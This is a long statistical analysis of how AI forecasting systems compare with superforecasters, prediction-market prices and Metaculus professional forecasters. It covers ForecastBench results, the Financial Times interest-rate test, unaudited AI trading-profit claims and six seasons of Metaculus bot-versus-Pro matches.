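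The later results held up better. FRI dates parity on dataset questions to May, and an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. On 16 July, FRI published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the tournament board as a whole. Cassi's system was the best of these, and both it and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary board, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters, up from one until very recently.

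On 11 August, Cassi's system still led on market questions, by 76.6 to 75.6.

### What the p-values show

"Statistically indistinguishable" refers to a test of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. FRI redrew the questions at random many times to see how much the accuracy gap would vary by chance. It reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time.

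None of these p-values is below the usual 5% threshold, so the data don't establish either a difference or equality. The 0.41 isn't the probability that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally good, and a test with few questions can produce a p-value like that even when the true gap is large. The xAI and Google DeepMind systems trailed by about one standard error, which is weak evidence that they were worse. Cassi's gap was about a quarter of a standard error, which is almost no evidence of a difference.

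In August, Cassi's adjusted Brier score on the market questions was 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. Combining the two margins of error Dominus gives for these questions produces a rough 95% range for the true difference, from about 0.029 better to about 0.020 worse. If it were 0.020 worse, Cassi's system would be as far behind the superforecasters as GPT-4.5 was overall in October 2025, when FRI said that superforecasters still outperformed the leading LLMs.

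Testing the AI systems on more questions won't fix this, because much of the uncertainty is in the superforecasters' scores. Their market score rests on 57 questions, so even if Cassi's true accuracy were known exactly, the comparison would still have a margin of error of about 0.017 either way. The dataset half has 521 resolved human forecasts, but these come from only about 110 questions, each counted at several deadlines. If a country's riots rise within a month, they are likely to be up after three months too, so the extra deadlines add less information than separate questions would.

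FRI compares all 17 entries on the preliminary board with the same superforecaster score, which is based on only 110 questions. If the superforecasters were unlucky on those questions, all 17 entries benefit, so they are not 17 separate confirmations. The top three all come from one company, Torchcast.

AI systems also have more chances to score well by luck because there are so many of them. FRI asked superforecasters and other groups when AI would beat the 2024 score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The best of several hundred entries has probably been somewhat lucky. But such luck would more easily explain one system at the top than a cluster from three developers, who built their systems separately and all came close.

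In its July report, FRI cautions that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Two-year-old human forecasts

Good Judgment has been the benchmark's most persistent critic. A cheap AI forecaster would threaten its business, but most of its criticisms are based on facts that FRI itself has published, so readers can check them.

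Good Judgment's main complaint is that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with people who stopped forecasting in July 2024. It called the July announcement "clickbait" for this reason. The age of the human forecasts matters because superforecasters may have improved since then, partly by using LLMs themselves, in which case matching their 2024 performance would not mean matching them in 2026. The statistical chain linking the two groups also keeps getting longer. FRI agrees that this makes the comparison less reliable over time, but the resulting error could favor either side. The age of the forecasts does not by itself put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, because FRI scores them on events that were in the future when they answered.

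Good Judgment adds that developers can now study the templates for the dataset questions and tune a system to them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. Such a system would be good at forecasting next month's riot count, but its score would be weaker evidence of how well it forecasts other kinds of questions. In response, FRI announced updated dataset questions for the autumn.

The superforecasters also worked under unusual conditions. Good Judgment normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, has some of them challenge the reasoning, and updates the forecast as news comes in. ForecastBench averaged eight per question, and they could not update their forecasts after the nine days. In April, Good Judgment said that the superforecasters "did not work in teams", which is too strong, since they could read and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine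 days.

Like the human forecasters, the AI systems can't update their forecasts. ForecastBench compares one set of answers from each side, which is a fair test of who forecasts better on a given day. It can't show whether an AI system matches a team that follows a question for months, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments give good reason to think such a team would do better than the 2024 median.

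### Whether the questions are the right ones

Good Judgment takes its questions from people with decisions to make, and says it would have started with such questions if it had helped design the study. It considers many of ForecastBench's questions too easy to answer from records. By design, half the score comes from dataset questions, such as next month's temperature in a city. Nobody would hire superforecasters to predict that, because meteorologists have models for it.

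FRI partly accepts this. It thinks LLMs may have an advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up figures and work out base rates. It regarded Cassi's lead on market questions as significant because those more often call for judgment about one-off events. But Good Judgment objects that market questions also vary in kind. FRI's own examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports records help a great deal with the first question, as climate records do with the second.

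Many market questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone forecasts them. Dominus found that the market price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% for half of the market questions. A good forecaster has little chance to stand out on such questions, so a lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment about novel events than FRI suggests.

ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities spread over several options or a range of numbers. Most questions with distant deadlines are still open, so the scores so far are weighted towards short-term ones. The benchmark doesn't test whether an AI system can work out what to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, AI-written questions had ambiguous resolution rules or relied on data that didn't exist.

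Superforecasters would not necessarily win on the questions ForecastBench omits. Good Judgment says LLMs haven't equalled them in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and it has published no scores. ForecastBench's results, by contrast, are public and cover a wide range of subjects that no competitor chose. They support a finding of parity on short-term, yes-or-no questions about mostly well-documented matters.

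### One system against the median of many people

The benchmark puts AI systems at a disadvantage in one respect, although the objections so far suggest that it favors them too much. A reader of the October 2025 results, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that FRI compared a single LLM's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, so only the humans benefited from averaging. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

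The objection was valid for GPT-4.5, which gave one answer per question. It applies less to the systems that matched the superforecasters in 2026, because developers had also begun averaging forecasts. xAI's January entry averaged eight forecasts, the same as the average number of superforecasters who answered each question. But repeated runs of one model share many mistakes, so xAI probably gained less from averaging than the superforecasters did.

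ForecastBench therefore understates how well AI systems compare with individual superforecasters. If a system really matches the median forecast of eight superforecasters, it is probably more accurate than most of the eight would be alone under the same conditions.

### The new round of superforecasters

New human forecasts would best answer most of these objections. In July, FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It also announced questions that ask for quantiles, such as the figure that next quarter's inflation has a 90% chance of staying below, so forecasters would no longer be limited to yes-or-no questions.

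There is no sign yet that either has produced results. On 19 November, after talking to FRI staff, Alexander still cited the July report as the evidence from ForecastBench.

A new round would have to be much larger than the first to settle the matter. Judging by the spread of the superforecasters' scores in 2024, measuring their accuracy to within 0.005 would take about 650 resolved market questions, more than eleven times as many as their score now includes. Fewer would be enough if people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, because some of the luck in how those questions resolved would affect both groups' scores. Questions also resolve slowly. Two years after the first round, 33 of its 90 market questions were still not in the superforecasters' score.

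Good Judgment fears that another one-off survey would only "reset the clock". It would prefer a continuous, open contest in which people and machines update their forecasts in public, answering questions in several formats from public and private decision makers. Such a contest would test the full process Good Judgment sells, but it would also reward frequent updating, as the Cup does, unless the organisers used spot scores.

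## AI forecasts against market prices

Market prices are often a free alternative to superforecasters and AI systems for estimating the probability of an election result or a rate cut. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that costs 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore combines what many traders know.

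Where an active market exists, an AI forecast is useful only if it adds information that the price doesn't already reflect. The evidence on whether AI forecasts do this comes from ForecastBench's market questions, a *Financial Times* test on interest rates, and the trading profits AI companies report.

### GPT-4.5 and the shown price

In October 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best LLM on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it had mostly copied the market price it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about half a percentage point of the price.

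Copying market prices earns a model a good score because the prices are accurate, but that score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. Copying also made the models' improvement look slower. The best LLMs' scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when they saw the price, and by 0.036 a year when they had neither the price nor any tools.

In August 2026 Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, calculated how much seeing the market price improved models' forecasts. FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without it. Across 30 pairs of runs, the median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30 pairs.

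Submitting the shown market price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models' adjustments typically made the forecast less accurate. The models had no web access, so this may not hold for systems that can search for news.

### What copying would score

FRI scores each forecast against the market price on the due date, so a forecaster who copied that price on every question would differ from the market by exactly zero.

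The shown price is slightly less accurate than the price on the due date because it is ten days older. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. The adjusted scores below include August's average difficulty of 0.0769.

| Forecasts submitted | Brier score minus the market's | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
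| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Shown price | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

Dominus thinks FRI should draw a line on the leaderboard at the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price it was shown, and calls this the "copier line". Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (about three quarters) scored no higher than that.

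In the table, ten days of news improved the market's score by 0.0076, and Cassi's lead over the market is almost three times as large.

An edge this large is hard to get even with perfect judgment. If the price is m and the true probability is q, a forecaster who knows q exactly will beat the price by (m − q)² on average. To gain 0.022 per question, that forecaster would need prices that were typically wrong by about 15 percentage points. Half of the benchmark's market prices are within five points of 0% or 100%, where errors that large must be rare, so the other half would have to be wrong by about 21 points. Some of the measured edge is therefore probably luck.

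Some of the AI systems' success against market prices may also reflect weak prices. ForecastBench calls the questions from all four of its sources market questions, but only Polymarket's prices come from people trading with real money. Manifold's traders use play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without any trading. A system that beats this mixture may not be able to beat a busy exchange.

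### 527 entries against the market

Dominus then compared the market with each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons.

Running 527 tests makes a correction necessary because, with so many, some entries could look better than the market by luck. An entry exactly as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of getting a 95% range entirely on the better side of zero. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all of those were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by luck. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did look significantly better.

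For a formal correction, Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all findings. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold. The threshold is 0.05 divided by 527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. An entry passes if its p-value, or any larger one, is below the threshold for that p-value's place in the list.

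Cassi's p-value was 0.004, about 40 times the limit for the entry at the top of the list. It would have passed if more than 40 entries had done that well. So many entries did badly that 442 passed the equivalent test for poor performance.

The result that no entry beat the market is less informative than it sounds, because the test could not have identified a lone winner. Dominus calculated the p-values by redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times, so no p-value could be smaller than 0.0005. Even a system that beat the market by a wide margin could not have passed unless at least five others had also reached that minimum. This made no difference to Cassi's system, whose p-value was well above the minimum.

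Dominus also says the 442 entries lost to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the price on the due date. An entry could be slightly more accurate than the shown price and still less accurate than the later one, so the number that did worse than the shown price is probably below 442. However, the later price is a fair standard for AI systems with search tools because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, a system with web access could have looked up a current price.

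### Why two entries got their own tests

A researcher who names one entry before looking at the data doesn't have to correct for the other 526. Dominus also reports uncorrected results for Cassi's system and the superforecasters because others had already singled them out. FRI had named Cassi's system in its July report, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters in its reply. Without the correction, both beat the market. The 95% range for Cassi's edge is 0.0055 to 0.0403 (p = 0.004), and for the superforecasters' it is 0.0016 to 0.0354 (p = 0.017).

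This reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, because FRI chose them as its human standard in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which FRI named because it had done so well on market questions. Dominus then tested the system partly on those same results. A test that used only questions resolved after the July report would avoid this problem.

The superforecasters' edge is therefore somewhat better established than Cassi's, even though it is smaller and rests on only 57 questions.

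An AI system that is less accurate than the market may still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. Suppose the market price is typically 10 points from the true probability, an AI forecast is typically 15 points from it, and their errors are unrelated. A mixture of 70% market and 30% AI would typically be off by about 8 points. If the AI system got most of its forecast from the price, the two would share most of their errors and mixing them would help very little. Dominus didn't test mixtures, so some of the 442 may contain information that the market lacks.

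### Resemblance is not proof of copying

Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had examined whether the top systems make their own forecasts or just collect market prices "with extra steps". It pointed out that FRI's parity report didn't mention GPT-4.5's copying.

Many entries' forecasts resemble market prices. Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 with a correlation to market prices above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%.

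There is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 copied market prices. FRI ran the model itself and included the market price in the prompt, and the model often gave the same number as its forecast. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell whether their systems used the price they were shown, looked up a newer one, or did neither.

A close match can also arise without copying. If a market gives some far-fetched event a 1% chance, any competent forecaster will give a similar forecast. Because so many market prices are close to 0% or 100%, two good forecasters working independently would still agree closely on much of the benchmark, and their correlation would be high. A system could also resemble the market and still improve on it, if it starts from the price on every question and departs from it only when it has found something the traders missed.

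The superforecasters worked partly this way, and some mentioned the price in their explanations. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Scores are better evidence than resemblance of whether a system is just copying the market price. Copying that price scores at most 72.3 on these questions, even when the price is fresh, so it can't account for Cassi's 76.6. Luck or good judgment might explain the difference, or the system might be copying from better markets. A question taken from Manifold may concern an event that people also trade for real money on Polymarket or Kalshi. An AI system that found and submitted one of those prices could beat the Manifold price without any judgment about the event itself. Its forecast would still be useful to someone who had seen only the Manifold price, but not to someone who could check all three markets.

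### The *Financial Times* test on interest rates

Decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a harder test, because so much money depends on them. Futures markets, Kalshi and Polymarket provide probabilities for each meeting, and professional traders watch for mistakes in them.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards by an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters. The comparison was a backtest, meaning that the testers already knew the outcomes. Good Judgment, whose summary is the fullest account of the results, says the newspaper controlled for the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) so that its forecasts couldn't simply reproduce Fed decisions from its training data.

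The AI system was about as accurate as the market. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, likewise says that AI predicts rate decisions no better or worse than the market.

The system's explanations suggest that it ended up about level with the market because it followed market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed as starting points Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities. A model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer, but the system's results are consistent with this one. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify and correct the market's errors.

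Backtests often overstate how accurate AI systems are, because information from after the event can slip through the controls. Any such leak here would strengthen the conclusion, because the AI system would have failed to beat the market even with that help.

The superforecasters did better than the market and the AI system, according to Good Judgment. In September 2025 they kept their forecast of a Fed rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92% and the AI system at 88%, their Brier scores were 0.0064 and 0.0144, and the superforecasters' score was zero.

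One such success is little evidence of better judgment. Moving a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 96%, and one cut isn't enough to tell whether it was. Under Metaculus's log score, a wrong forecast of 100% would have lost an unlimited number of points.

The newspaper's longer record of comparing superforecasters with futures markets, which began well before the AI test, is more persuasive. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average in 2024 and 2025. The newspaper's data journalist, Joel Suss, wrote that their advantage was "looking less fluky as time goes on". They were also ahead in 2023, according to another Suss article quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. Good Judgment sells the forecasts and chose the quotations, but the newspaper is a separate organization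 and measured the accuracy itself.

Even so, the test with the AI system can have covered at most 14 meetings, because the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. The outcomes of many of those were nearly certain in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi's traders put the chance of no change at 99% before the January 2026 meeting. If it is right, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The comparison therefore depends on the few meetings where the outcome was in doubt, and a 30% advantage in average error may be small in absolute terms.

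Futures prices are also imperfect probabilities. Banks and investors buy these contracts partly to protect themselves against a change in rates, and they may knowingly pay a little more than the odds justify. Superforecasters can beat the published probability by ignoring that extra cost, even if the traders judged the Fed correctly.

Good Judgment argues that the AI system's reliance on prices is a permanent handicap. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung sharply towards the view that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment says an AI system anchored to the market "structurally cannot" hold steady like this, because its forecast will move whenever the market does.

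A system that copies the market price will repeat the market's mistakes, but AI systems don't have to copy it. A developer could hide the price from the model until it has made its own forecast, then combine the two. The model's own forecast might be poor, as it was for FRI's models when they had neither the price nor the web. Nobody tested an AI system on the 2023 episode, so it illustrates the danger of following prices but doesn't show that an AI would have made the same mistake.

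The *Financial Times* result shows that matching the market can be of little use. Anyone can read the FedWatch figure for free, and an AI system that reproduces it adds nothing for a reader who already has it.

### From $35 to $2 million

Trading is a different kind of test, because a forecaster who can spot wrong prices should be able to make money from them. Several AI companies say they have. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes Scott Alexander's conversations with founders at a prediction market conference in the summer of 2026. The founder of Preseen told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder of FutureSearch said that his company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

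South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, gives almost the same figure for the Kalshi account, roughly $1.9 million, and adds that the founder made the money before the company existed. The investor praises Preseen for publishing its scores and letting others record them. That is a fair description of Preseen's Metaculus results, but the Kalshi profit figure comes from the founder, and his investor repeating it isn't independent confirmation.

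Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000 (Alexander loosely calls it 100,000). That takes nearly 16 doublings, or one every two weeks for seven months. If every price on Kalshi were fair, no betting strategy could have more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, and trading fees would lower the chance further.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for one trader chosen at random. But Alexander heard about this trader because he had won, and losers have less reason to talk about their results. If a million people had each tried to turn $35 into $2 million at fair prices, as many as 17 might have succeeded without any skill. Far fewer people probably tried anything so bold, so if the account is accurate, the founder very likely had some advantage over other traders. Most people on Kalshi have no such advantage. Over 70% of its traders lost money in six months,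 according to The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026).

Alexander says he believes the founders, but he cites no audited accounts. An auditor could check whether the founder added money along the way, whether he had other accounts that lost money, and what fees he paid. The trading log might also show how often he overruled the AI, which affects whether the profit is evidence about AI forecasting.

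FutureSearch's claim is harder to interpret. Its portfolio is market-neutral, meaning it balances shares it expects to rise against bets that others will fall, so its return doesn't depend on the whole market going up. Alexander doesn't say how long the company had been trading or how much money it had invested, and he admits the result could be luck. If the return on such a portfolio typically varies by 15 percentage points a year, a manager with no skill would gain at least 25% about one year in twenty. Many people are now trying to trade with AI, so some will have a year like that by chance.

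A controlled trial would be much better evidence than the founders' stories. Several AI systems could start with equal sums on the same markets, under rules fixed in advance, and the organisers could publish every trade, including the losing systems' trades. The founders' stories have none of these safeguards.

### How speed and coverage make money

Even an audited profit wouldn't show that an AI system forecasts better than people. Alexander thinks the best human forecasters could probably beat the stock market too, and notes that hedge funds such as Bridgewater try to hire them. An AI system can also make money in ways that don't require better judgment about any event.

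A program can make more money than a person by trading faster, even if their forecasts are equally good. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents when news breaks that raises the true chance to 75%. A program that buys within seconds can expect to make 15 cents per contract. A person who reads the news an hour later and also estimates 75% can expect to make nothing, because the contract already costs 75 cents.

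The number of markets a forecaster can cover can matter even more. A person may need several hours to find a market with a wrong price and several more to analyse it, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Suppose someone finds three such markets a week and bets $2,000 in each, paying 50 cents a contract when the true chance is 55%. The expected profit is 10% of the stake, or $600 a week. A bot bets $500 in each of 200 markets a week with half the edge, paying 50 cents when the true chance is 52.5%. Its expected profit is 5% of the stake, or $5,000 a week, about eight times the person's, even though it is worse at judging each question.

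Some trading hardly involves forecasting. A program can offer to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52, and earn the difference whenever other traders accept both offers. It needs a reasonable estimate of the current price and has to react quickly when news arrives, but it doesn't need better information about the event than other traders have.

Traders can also choose what to bet on and ignore every market where the price looks right, whereas ForecastBench requires an answer to nearly every question and fills in missing forecasts with 50%. An AI system could do worse than the market on average on ForecastBench and still make money on the few questions where it has information that the price doesn't reflect. The findings that most AI entries lose to market prices and that some AI traders profit are therefore compatible.

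A forecaster can also add information to market prices without making money. If a system improves on prices by one percentage point, trading costs may cancel out the whole gain.

Alexander asked the founder who had made the $2 million whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it. Others with similar systems had also begun to compete with him. His answer suggests that much of the profit came from many small pricing mistakes in thinly traded markets, and that this ability may not carry over to closely watched markets such as those for Fed decisions.

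### Preseen's win in Market Pulse

Preseen's best documented result in finance came from a forecasting tournament, not from trading. In the second quarter of 2026, its bot won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, ahead of every human entrant, including MarcosO, who was in the top ten of the spring Metaculus Cup. South Park Commons says the bot won by a wide margin and was the first to win a Metaculus tournament against a field of people.

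Metaculus ran the contest and kept the scores, so this is much firmer evidence than the Kalshi story. But it is only one tournament, so the result depends partly on luck, and it compares the bot only with the people who entered. A bot can beat them without beating market prices. For example, a good forecast of a share price in a month puts today's price near the middle and spreads the probability about as widely as the share has moved in the past. A program can calculate this for every question and update it every day. Many people will guess too narrow a range or leave an old forecast standing after the price has moved, so the program can win the contest without predicting whether the share will go up or down.

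Alexander guesses that bots are very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. Market Pulse supports his guess about finance, but the *Financial Times* test is evidence against it, since the superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI system on interest rates. The results may differ because the tasks do. Calculation and regular updating help a lot in setting a good range for a share price, while the hard part of a Fed decision is knowing when traders have overreacted. That explanation is only a guess, because the evidence is one tournament and at most 14 meetings.

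In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its customers could use AI agents to trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026). As more of these agents trade, they will correct more of the small pricing errors that early bots profited from, and market prices will increasingly reflect AI forecasts. An AI forecaster that only matches the market in a few years may therefore be matching other AI systems, and may be accurate enough to have beaten the market of 2025.

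## Metaculus teams: professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus has matched a team of its Pro Forecasters against a team of bots in six seasons since July 2024. These matches avoid the main weaknesses of the Cup and ForecastBench. Both sides answer the same questions within the same few days, so nobody has to estimate whose questions were harder or rely on human forecasts from two years earlier. Metaculus pays the Pros to answer, and it scores only the forecast in place when a question closes, so bots gain no advantage from updating daily.

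The Pros have won all six matches. They won three of the first four clearly, but their margins in both 2026 matches could easily be due to luck.

Metaculus has interests on both sides. It sells its Pros' services and uses donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to help cover the bots' running costs.

### How a match works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. It also gave ten Pros a random selection of each week's questions, with three days to answer each one. The bots answered those questions in the last 90 minutes of the three days. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Both sides were scored on the same 99 questions: 63 yes-or-no, 27 numerical and nine with several options.

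The Pros had more time and could read one another's forecasts and discuss the question, while each bot worked alone. But the bots always answered just before the deadline, with the latest news, whereas a Pro who finished a forecast on Monday might not update it before the question closed on Wednesday night.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by scores on questions that the Pros didn't answer. In spring, it ranked the 173 bots by their total scores on 198 such questions, and the top ten became the team. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) explains that selecting the team separately avoids the problem of multiple comparisons. If the team were the ten bots with the best scores on the questions the Pros also answered, some would be there by luck. Even for GreeneiBot2, which won the whole bot tournament, the average score on those questions had a margin of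 error of six points either way.

It then combines each team's forecasts into one. On a yes-or-no question it takes the median. On a question with several options it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become about 56%, 33% and 11%. On a numerical question it averages the members' probability distributions.

### Six seasons of results

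The table gives the bot team's head-to-head score, where a negative figure means the Pros did better. The last column converts each score into the probability the bot team would typically have given to an outcome that occurred, if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast where the Pros said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
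| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

The summer interval is estimated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. At that p-value, the Pros' lead of 0.26 points is about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error is about 3.2 points. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. For spring, Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247, or about 0.49 two-sided.

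In 2024 the Pros' lead was obvious even without choosing a bot team. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that in the first season the Pros' median forecast was more accurate than each of the 34 bots that answered more than half of the questions. The best bots were worse than the Pros both at calibration and at telling likely events from unlikely ones. By the end of the year, Metaculus found that the top bot was well calibrated, like the Pros, but the Pros were still better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

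The 2024 scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Metaculus originally used a statistical test to decide how many bots to put on the team. This gave a team of nine bots in the first season and, it seems, only one in the second. Since early 2025, Metaculus has used the top ten. Wilson and Bash report that it also added numerical and multiple-choice questions at that time.

### Frequent small wins and rare large ones

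In spring 2026 the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, the Pros would have won that many only about once in 200 seasons. Yet they led by just 1.25 points on average, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. If the Pros' wins averaged 10 points, for example, the bots' must have averaged about 14.

A forecaster can outscore another on most questions and still be less accurate overall. Suppose one forecaster gives a series of events a 95% chance, another gives them 90%, and 90% of them happen. The first forecaster wins nine questions in ten by about 5 points each and loses the other by 69, so finishes about 2 points a question behind. The Pros may have been slightly overconfident in this way, or the bots may have been lucky on the few questions that affected the scores most.

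A single question can matter a great deal. Metaculus gives the example of whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros said 78%, partly because Musk had attended the previous two and was close to Donald Trump. The bots said 20%, giving more weight to the lack of any report that he planned to go. He didn't attend, so the bots gained

100 × ln(0.80/0.22) ≈ 129 points

Spread over 99 questions, that is 1.3 points a question, slightly more than the Pros' entire lead in spring 2026.

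### How small a gap 99 questions can detect

The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the bots' score, which implies a standard error of about 1.82 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a typical spread of about 18.2 points on a single question.

Researchers often plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 95% level, which they call 80% power. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to reach it four times in five. To detect a true gap of 2 points, the match would need

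(2.8 × 18.2 / 2)² ≈ 650 questions

Collecting 650 questions would take more than two years, at about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year. A match of 99 questions has only about a one in five chance of detecting a gap of that size. Even 650 may be too few. If the summer match also had about 100 questions, its standard error implies a spread of about 32 points a question, and by the same calculation about 2,000 questions would be needed.

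A gap of 2 points would be worth knowing about, because it is about three quarters of what a forecaster gains on average by saying 80% instead of 70% when the true chance is 80%.

The two 2026 results therefore don't show that the teams were equally good. A match can only show that two teams are within some chosen distance of each other. The spring interval fits just inside 5 points either way, so it supports the claim that the teams were within 5 points of each other, but not that they were within 2.

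Combining the two seasons reduces the uncertainty a little. The average score, weighted by precision, is −1.0, with a 95% range of about −4.1 to 2.1. This assumes the gap was the same in both matches, although the bots, and perhaps the Pros, changed between them. On these figures, the Pros' lead in 2026 was probably no more than about 4 points, compared with 20 in mid-2025, and the bots may have been slightly better.

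### Results by type of question

In mid-2025 the bots trailed on every type of question. In spring 2026 they were ahead on numerical ones:

| Type of question | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Several options | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numerical | −23.2 | 3.47 |

The spring differences are all small enough to be due to luck. If results vary by about 18 points per question for every question type, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for the yes-or-no questions, 7 for the numerical questions and 12 for the nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus advises against giving these figures much weight.

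The format of some numerical questions can also favor bots. The answer to these questions had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but forecasters could put probability on any value in a range. Some bot makers noticed that they could score better by putting all their probability on the whole numbers, which produced a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Bots can submit such a forecast more easily than people, who have to build it by clicking on a screen. Metaculus converted the affected questions to a format that removes the advantage, but any it missed would make the bots look better than they are.

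Metaculus's system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's stated range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst answers. The form that people fill in blocks such forecasts too, so the rule applies to both sides, but it may help whichever side makes more of these mistakes.

### Individual Pros against individual bots

Metaculus also ranked everyone individually on the 99 spring questions, by the total of their peer scores. Nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot:

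| Place | Forecaster | Average peer score | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro A | 25.3 | 99 |
| 9 | Pro I | 20.6 | 98 |
| 10 | GreeneiBot2 | 20.5 | 94 |
| 11 | Preseen-Atlas | 19.3 | 97 |
| 12 | Pro J | 18.6 | 99 |
| 13 | SynapseSeer | 18.2 | 99 |
| 15 | Preseen-Chestnut | 23.2 | 71 |

Some of these rankings depend on how many questions each entrant answered. Preseen-Chestnut averaged more points per question than six of the Pros but came 15th because it did not answer 28 of the 99 questions. It would have come fifth if it had kept the same average on all of them. That average is very uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from 11 to 35 points.

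The individual Pros were still clearly stronger, averaging about 22.6 points. Six of the bot team's ten members made the top 20, and those six averaged about 18. So a typical Pro was around 5 points ahead of a typical member of the bot team, while the Pro team as a whole was ahead by only 1.25.

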